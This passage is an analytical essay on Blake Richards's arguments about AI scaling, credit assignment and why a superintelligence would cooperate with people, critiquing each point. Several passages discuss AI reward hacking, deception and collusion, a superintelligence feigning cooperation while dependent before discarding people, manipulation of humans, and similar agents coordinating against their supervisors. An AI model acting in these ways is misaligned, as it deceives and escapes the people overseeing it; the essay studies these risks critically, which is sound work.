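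Standard reinforcement learning has trouble with this partly because of discounting. To decide how good an action was, the algorithm multiplies each reward that followed by γᵗ and adds up the results, where t is the number of steps before the reward arrived and γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.99 and one action an hour, a reward thirty days later arrives after 720 steps and gets a weight of about 0.0007. Raising γ helps, but then everything else that happened during the month counts almost as much, and the effect of the one action becomes too small to distinguish from noise.

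Richards also talked about Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that standard algorithms had failed at for years. The difficulty in this game is exploration rather than credit assignment, which only becomes a problem once there is an outcome to explain. The player must get past a series of traps before scoring any points, so an algorithm that moves at random keeps dying and never finds a reward to learn from.

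Researchers at Uber got around the exploration problem in 2018 with Go-Explore, a program that saves promising places it has reached, returns to one and explores from there. If the first reward takes 20 correct moves in a row, with four choices each time, random play needs about 4²⁰ attempts on average, or roughly a trillion. A program that can save its place after every five correct moves needs about 4 × 4⁵, or 4,096. Go-Explore helps find the reward, but a program that has found one may still be unable to learn from a mistake it made a month ago. This long-term credit problem is separate from exploration, though one forum commenter thought Uber had solved it and saw this as a reason for optimism about reaching AGI.

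Trazzi pointed out on the forum that Richards did not explicitly use long-term credit assignment as evidence that powerful AI is hard to train. Some readers still wanted to know whether powerful AI would need it. One commenter listed ways to do without it. People or other AI systems could point out which actions had been useful, or designers could supervise a system's reasoning instead of waiting for results. A model might also learn to plan by getting good at a hard prediction task. After all, people don't make long-term plans mainly by trial and error.

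### What would change Richards's mind

To change Richards's mind about scale, scaling alone would have to produce systems in which "You couldn't find weird behaviors, no matter how hard you tried". He first ruled out "radically changing" the data or the architecture as models grew, then decided to "take out the word radically", which ruled out any change to either. He allowed that the odd behaviour might disappear after another couple of orders of magnitude of scaling.

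A LessWrong commenter replied that an AI could speed up research or take over the world "while also exhibiting occasional weird silly behaviors". The commenter added that its failures would not always look like human ones, and that people would have silly deficiencies from its point of view too. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone suggested a quiz in which players guess whether a person or an AI made a mistake. Both commenters were right that silly mistakes don't make a system safe. Richards's test was a reasonable test of the claim that scale is enough, but a system could fail it for years and still be dangerous.

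More recent worries are about AI that cheats or deceives. In their interview, Patel and Greenblatt discussed recent incidents of AI systems colluding and deceiving people, as well as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its designers intended.

Richards saw weird, silly behaviour as a sign that a system lacks intelligence. Cheating doesn't quite fit that description, because an agent that finds a way to pass a test without doing the work may understand the test very well. Reinforcement learning can encourage cheating, because it rewards a high score however the model got it. A larger model trained in the same way might make fewer silly mistakes and be better at cheating.

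Nobody has cleanly run the test that Richards set, because companies changed their training methods as they scaled up. They added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and changed the data and parts of the architecture. Comparing a newer model with an older one therefore doesn't show how much of any improvement in behaviour came from scale. A proper test would need models that differed only in size, up to the largest that anyone can afford, and a company would have little reason to pay for the largest when it already knew a better way to train it. Any odd behaviour that remains is still weak evidence for Richards, because if scale and better methods together haven't removed it, scale alone probably wouldn't have either.

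## Later arguments: why a superintelligence would cooperate with people

In 2022 Richards doubted that AI would ever be better than people at everything. A year later he supposed that it would be, but argued that people would very probably survive because a truly intelligent machine would see that it needed them.

According to the newsletter Obsolete, the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton began warning in May 2023 that advanced AI could cause human extinction. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton had taught and mentored Richards, who worked at Mila, where Bengio was scientific director.

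In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar accept the premise of superintelligence "for the sake of argument" and explain why they still think extinction is very unlikely. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Lajoie and Sridhar are at Mila. *The Economist* also ran Richards's article "Fears about AI's Existential Risk Are Overdone" beside one in which Bengio explained his concerns.

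When Richards discussed the article on the Super Data Science Podcast that November, he described the real differences of opinion as "relatively small". He thought it possible, perhaps likely, that misaligned AI systems would soon do things with very bad consequences. He disagreed with Bengio and others about whether a rogue superintelligence would wipe out or enslave all of humanity, which he called "a pretty wild hypothetical". The prospect of superintelligence was part of what alarmed Bengio and Hinton, but it made Richards more confident that AI would eventually cooperate with people.

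### What changed after 2022

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a single scale of intelligence? | No | No |
| How much will one system be able to do? | Separate systems for science, robotics and conversation | Most of the things by which we judge human intelligence |
| Are data and scale enough? | No, architecture matters too | They account for much of the progress, but language models also need something like episodic memory |
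| Why won't AI wipe people out? | An AI that is good at coding need not be good at manipulating people | A truly intelligent AI would want people to survive |

Episodic memory is memory of particular events in one's own life, including when and where they happened. Richards thought people rely on it to plan, and that a language model would need some equivalent to match people across as wide a range of tasks. He didn't think engineers would have to copy the brain's cells to provide it.

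Richards's claim that intelligence has no single scale is hard to reconcile with the new argument. If there are many kinds of intelligence, a system could be superb at designing weapons or breaking into computers but poor at judging what its own survival requires. Richards defined intelligence as the ability to adhere to a norm, so he could answer that a system intelligent about survival would, by definition, make good choices about surviving. But that answer covers only systems that have this norm and are good at following it, and on his account the first dangerous system might not be one of them.

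### The argument from ecology

Richards thought that many computer scientists misunderstood natural selection. They assumed that a machine which wanted to survive and reproduce would try to dominate people, when evolution mostly favours species that find a niche complementary to the others around them. Put together from the essay and the interview, his argument runs:

1. One species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, by hunting it, or by changing its climate or habitat.
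2. AI acting on its own does none of these things to people.
3. AI depends on people, who mine the metals, make the chips and generate the electricity.
4. A superintelligence that wanted to survive would therefore try to keep people alive.

Richards and colleagues add that superior intelligence does not decide these contests. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species died out, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

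This example is less reassuring than it looks, because the plants changed the air as a side effect of growing. People fear that a powerful AI could similarly make the world unfit to live in while pursuing some other goal. A species can cause extinctions without being intelligent, but intelligence may still make it much easier.

In the interview Richards went further and said that two species compete for dominance only when they occupy the same niche. Rhinos are a problem for that claim, because people don't graze on the savannah, yet poachers have brought rhinos close to extinction for their horns. The essay's list at least covers this case, since it includes hunting.

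Richards replied that people will eventually wipe themselves out if they go on wiping out other species, so their behaviour is "an example of human stupidity, not human intelligence". People may be unable to survive the loss of whole ecosystems, but they don't need every species in them. Californians killed off their grizzly bears about a century ago and have managed without them. A superintelligence could likewise need human industry without needing most humans.

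It is also unclear how far natural selection applies to AI, since companies decide which systems to build and copy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied it to AI in 2023 and reached the opposite conclusion from Richards. He argued that competition among companies and armies would favour AI systems that take over human work, deceive people and gain power. Richards could reply that customers also favour systems they can trust, although customers can judge only the behaviour they see, and deception is hard to see.

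### Would AI compete with us, hunt us or manipulate us?

The essay states that "AI is not competing for resources with human beings", since people supply whatever it uses. But data centres and homes draw on the same electricity grids, and the metals and land that data centres need have other uses. AI does not compete with people for these at present because people decide who gets what. The essay's claim therefore depends on people staying in charge, which is the point in dispute.

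Richards and colleagues make the same point about the environment. They consider AI's carbon emissions minuscule beside those of construction and transport, which together produce more than a third of the total, and note that "data centers do not build themselves". They also argue that AI cannot hunt because it has no body. It could kill large numbers of people if it had autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build the weapons and give it that control.

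The essay considers the objection that a superintelligence might get round all this by persuading people to build the power stations or fire the weapons. The authors reply that people already train each other and write software to resist scams such as phishing, and should do the same for manipulation by AI. They think that guessing at a superintelligence's tactics may be interesting but yields no concrete defences.

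This is the weakest part of the essay. Teaching people to spot today's scams is worth doing, but the essay assumes, for the sake of argument, a system better than humans at almost any cognitive task, including persuasion. In 2022 Richards could reply that a very good programmer need not be good at manipulating people. He can't use that reply after granting a superintelligence, and the essay offers nothing as strong in its place.

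### How long the dependence would last

The authors acknowledge that full automation would end AI's dependence on people. If mining, shipping, power generation, chip-making, data-centre construction and the supply chains between them were all automated, a superintelligence might decide that people were "superfluous or a drain on resources" and kill them. So their argument that people would survive depends heavily on how long full automation takes.

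They expect it to take a long time because robotics is progressing much more slowly than AI. Computers can easily copy software and automatically improve it, but nobody can copy a power station in a second. On the podcast, Richards said that a fully automated economy was "never going to happen in the next few decades". Evolution spent a very long time optimising the human body, and he thought engineers would need slow, careful work to design limbs and sensors that match it. Krohn objected that engineers can now train robot arms in simulators. Richards agreed that this helps a lot, but still expected factories and farms to need a "little primate, with dextrous hands" for whatever the robots couldn't handle.

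That was a reasonable forecast for robots designed by people. But designing robots is largely a cognitive task, and Richards and colleagues have granted that the system is better than people at almost all cognitive tasks. It would still have to wait for factories, materials and physical tests, so automation would not be instant. Richards and colleagues argue mainly from how long automation has taken with human engineers, which is a different question from how long it would take with superhuman ones.

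A superintelligence that understood its dependence on people would also have a reason to cooperate while it needed them and to work on needing them less. To an outside observer, its behaviour during that time would look just like the mutualism Richards predicts, in which both sides benefit.

Dependence doesn't guarantee good treatment either. The essay compares AI's need for people with our need for oxygen-producing plants, but we still clear forests, breed crops to suit ourselves and pull up plants we don't want. Richards had included the enslavement of humanity among the outcomes he thought unlikely, but a machine that needs human labour has a motive to control the labourers. Enslavement would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

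The economic principle of comparative advantage gives some hope that people might still be useful to AI after full automation. Even if one side is worse at every job, both sides can gain from trade when the weaker side does the jobs at which it is least bad. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that this does not protect the weaker side, whose labour may be worth less than the land it lives on. Suppose a person produces 3 units of goods a day, while machines could produce 10 with the land and energy that keep the person alive. The machines' owner does better by trading with the person than by leaving them idle, but would do better still by taking the land, which yields 7 more units a day than trading.

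### Checkpoints

Richards and colleagues argue that any route to extinction passes through checkpoints, visible steps at which people could notice the danger and intervene. These would include each major advance towards a fully automated economy, giving AI control over weapons of mass destruction, and greatly expanding its energy supply. They don't claim that people will be safe whatever happens, but they think we would know in advance if the risk became more credible.

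This idea is useful because it identifies evidence that should make a sceptic more worried. However, the essay does not specify how much automation would make existential risk a priority, and people can reach a checkpoint and keep automating. A company that automates its mines will save money whether or not doing so brings a fully automated economy closer.

Richards himself gave the best example of this, because he expected people to keep going at one of the essay's own checkpoints. He wanted military AI only to supplement human decisions, never to decide for itself to pull the trigger. But when Krohn described how jamming in the war in Ukraine pushes both sides towards drones that need no operator, Richards agreed. He expected armed forces everywhere to feel the same pressure, and rivalry between the great powers to "add fuel to that fire". That doesn't make catastrophe likely, but it means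 people may carry on despite a visible warning.

He didn't want a fully automated economy in any case. He thought people flourish when they have many different things to do, and read Krohn a passage by the novelist Robert Heinlein that ends "Specialization is for insects." He hoped AI would make writers, lawyers and office workers far more productive without replacing them, though he feared it might replace some of them.

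### Pascal's wager and the limits of attention

If extinction would be so terrible, should we not guard against it however unlikely it is? Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is eternal damnation. The importance of a risk, on this way of thinking, is

expected loss = probability × cost

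If the possible loss is infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite too, and the risk outranks everything else. The authors reply that nobody sets priorities this way. We spend little on deflecting asteroids, although one could kill us all, because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

They are right about infinite losses, but the case for taking AI risk seriously doesn't need one. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of eight million lives, without counting future generations. To dismiss that figure, one has to argue that the probability is much lower, and the essay gives no estimate. The comparison with Pascal therefore adds little to the ecological argument, which still has to show that the probability is tiny.

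The authors also ask why, if the danger is plausible, we don't stop all AI research or bomb data centres. Most AI researchers would refuse, so the authors suspect that these researchers don't really believe in the danger. But someone could put the risk at 5% and still oppose bombing data centres because it might start a war and would probably just move the research elsewhere.

Their practical worry is more persuasive. Legislators pass a limited number of laws each year, and researchers have limited time. Rules written with extinction in mind might also get in the way of other aims. Restricting the open release of models, for example, could make it harder to inspect them and easier for a few companies to dominate the market. But work on present harms and work on existential risk overlap a lot. They want research on detecting manipulative behaviour that emerges without anyone intending it,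 which would help against scams now and against a deceptive superintelligence later. They object to ranking existential risk from AI with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, but they don't want research on it to stop.

### The fear of unintelligent machines

Richards was more afraid of what he called "dumb AI systems". His favourite example was the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a very simple machine that ends the world by exploding its bombs automatically if anyone attacks the Soviet Union. He could also imagine an autonomous fighter jet making a decision that starts a war.

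For most commercial AI, he preferred independent audits that companies would pay for, as they do for credit ratings, with legal liability for those that were negligent. Where lives were at stake, he wanted heavier government regulation, as with medicines.

A person can share all these fears and still worry about superintelligence. If AI keeps improving, there will probably be intermediate systems that can do great damage but aren't wise enough to see that it would harm them too. Richards's reassurance doesn't apply to those systems, and some of them might come before any superintelligence wise enough to cooperate.

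### The 2025 paper on cooperation between AI agents

By November 2025 Richards was at Google, on the Paradigms of Intelligence team that Agüera y Arcas founded, while keeping his affiliations with McGill and Mila. He doesn't seem to have made any public statement about existential risk in 2025 or 2026, but he co-wrote, with 12 others, a long theoretical paper on when AI agents will cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from a problem in standard reinforcement learning, which treats an agent as separate from the world it is learning about. When several agents learn at once, each is part of the world the others are trying to predict.

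Their solution is self-prediction. The agent has one model that predicts both what it will observe and what it will do. It can then treat its own choices as evidence about any agent that works in a similar way. Two AI agents may be similar because they run on the same underlying model, or because they independently found the same solution to a problem.

The standard illustration is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. In the paper's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Under classical game theory, each should defect, because defecting gets it 1 more whatever the other does. Both then get 1. But an agent that knows it is playing its copy can reason that the copy will make the same choice. It would then get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting,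 so it should cooperate.

This is evidential decision theory, under which you choose the action you would most like to learn you had taken. Causal decision theory counts only your action's effects, and one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

The players needn't be perfect copies. If the other player acts as you do with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p on average, and defecting is worth p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p. Cooperating is better when 2p is greater than 3 − 2p, which means p is above 3/4.

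Meulemans and colleagues also analyze two identical agents that don't know they are identical. The agents play repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each assigns some probability to the other being a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's strategy is unrelated to its own. With these payoffs, the paper's formula implies that an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. If each starts at 30%, both defect in the first round. A copy was certain to make the same choice, while an unrelated player had, say, a 50% chance of doing so, so seeing the same choice raises each agent's estimate to 46%. Another matching round raises it to 63%, and from then on both cooperate.

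If the agents' initial belief that they face a copy is too weak, they never start cooperating. Some unrelated strategies would also defect for ever, so matching defections are only limited evidence that the other agent is a copy. If those strategies have a combined probability of 10%, an agent that starts with a 5% belief that it faces a copy never gets above about 34%. Both agents keep defecting, although they are identical and would do better by cooperating.

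Any link between this and the 2023 argument is an inference, and one shouldn't ascribe everything in the paper to Richards. In 2023 he expected AI and people to cooperate because they were different and needed different things, whereas the agents in the paper cooperate because they are alike. A person isn't a copy of an AI system, and it is far from clear that either would see its own choice as good evidence of what the other would choose.

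The authors hope that training agents together will help them work reliably in human society, including with people, but the practical uses they discuss involve coordination among AI agents. Many of these agents will share an underlying model, and recognising this might allow "robust coordination with minimal communication". That would be valuable if the agents were doing what people wanted, but it could also help agents that weren't to act together against the people supervising them, which the paper doesn't discuss.

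The theory extends AIXI, an idealised universal agent devised by Marcus Hutter, who is also one of the paper's authors. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight, so the equal weighting behind the no free lunch theorem doesn't apply to it. No computer could run AIXI or the new agents exactly, and how much of the cooperation would remain in the approximations that people can build is an open question. The authors also leave open how an agent could safely rewrite its own goals or decision procedure while staying aligned with its earlier goals.
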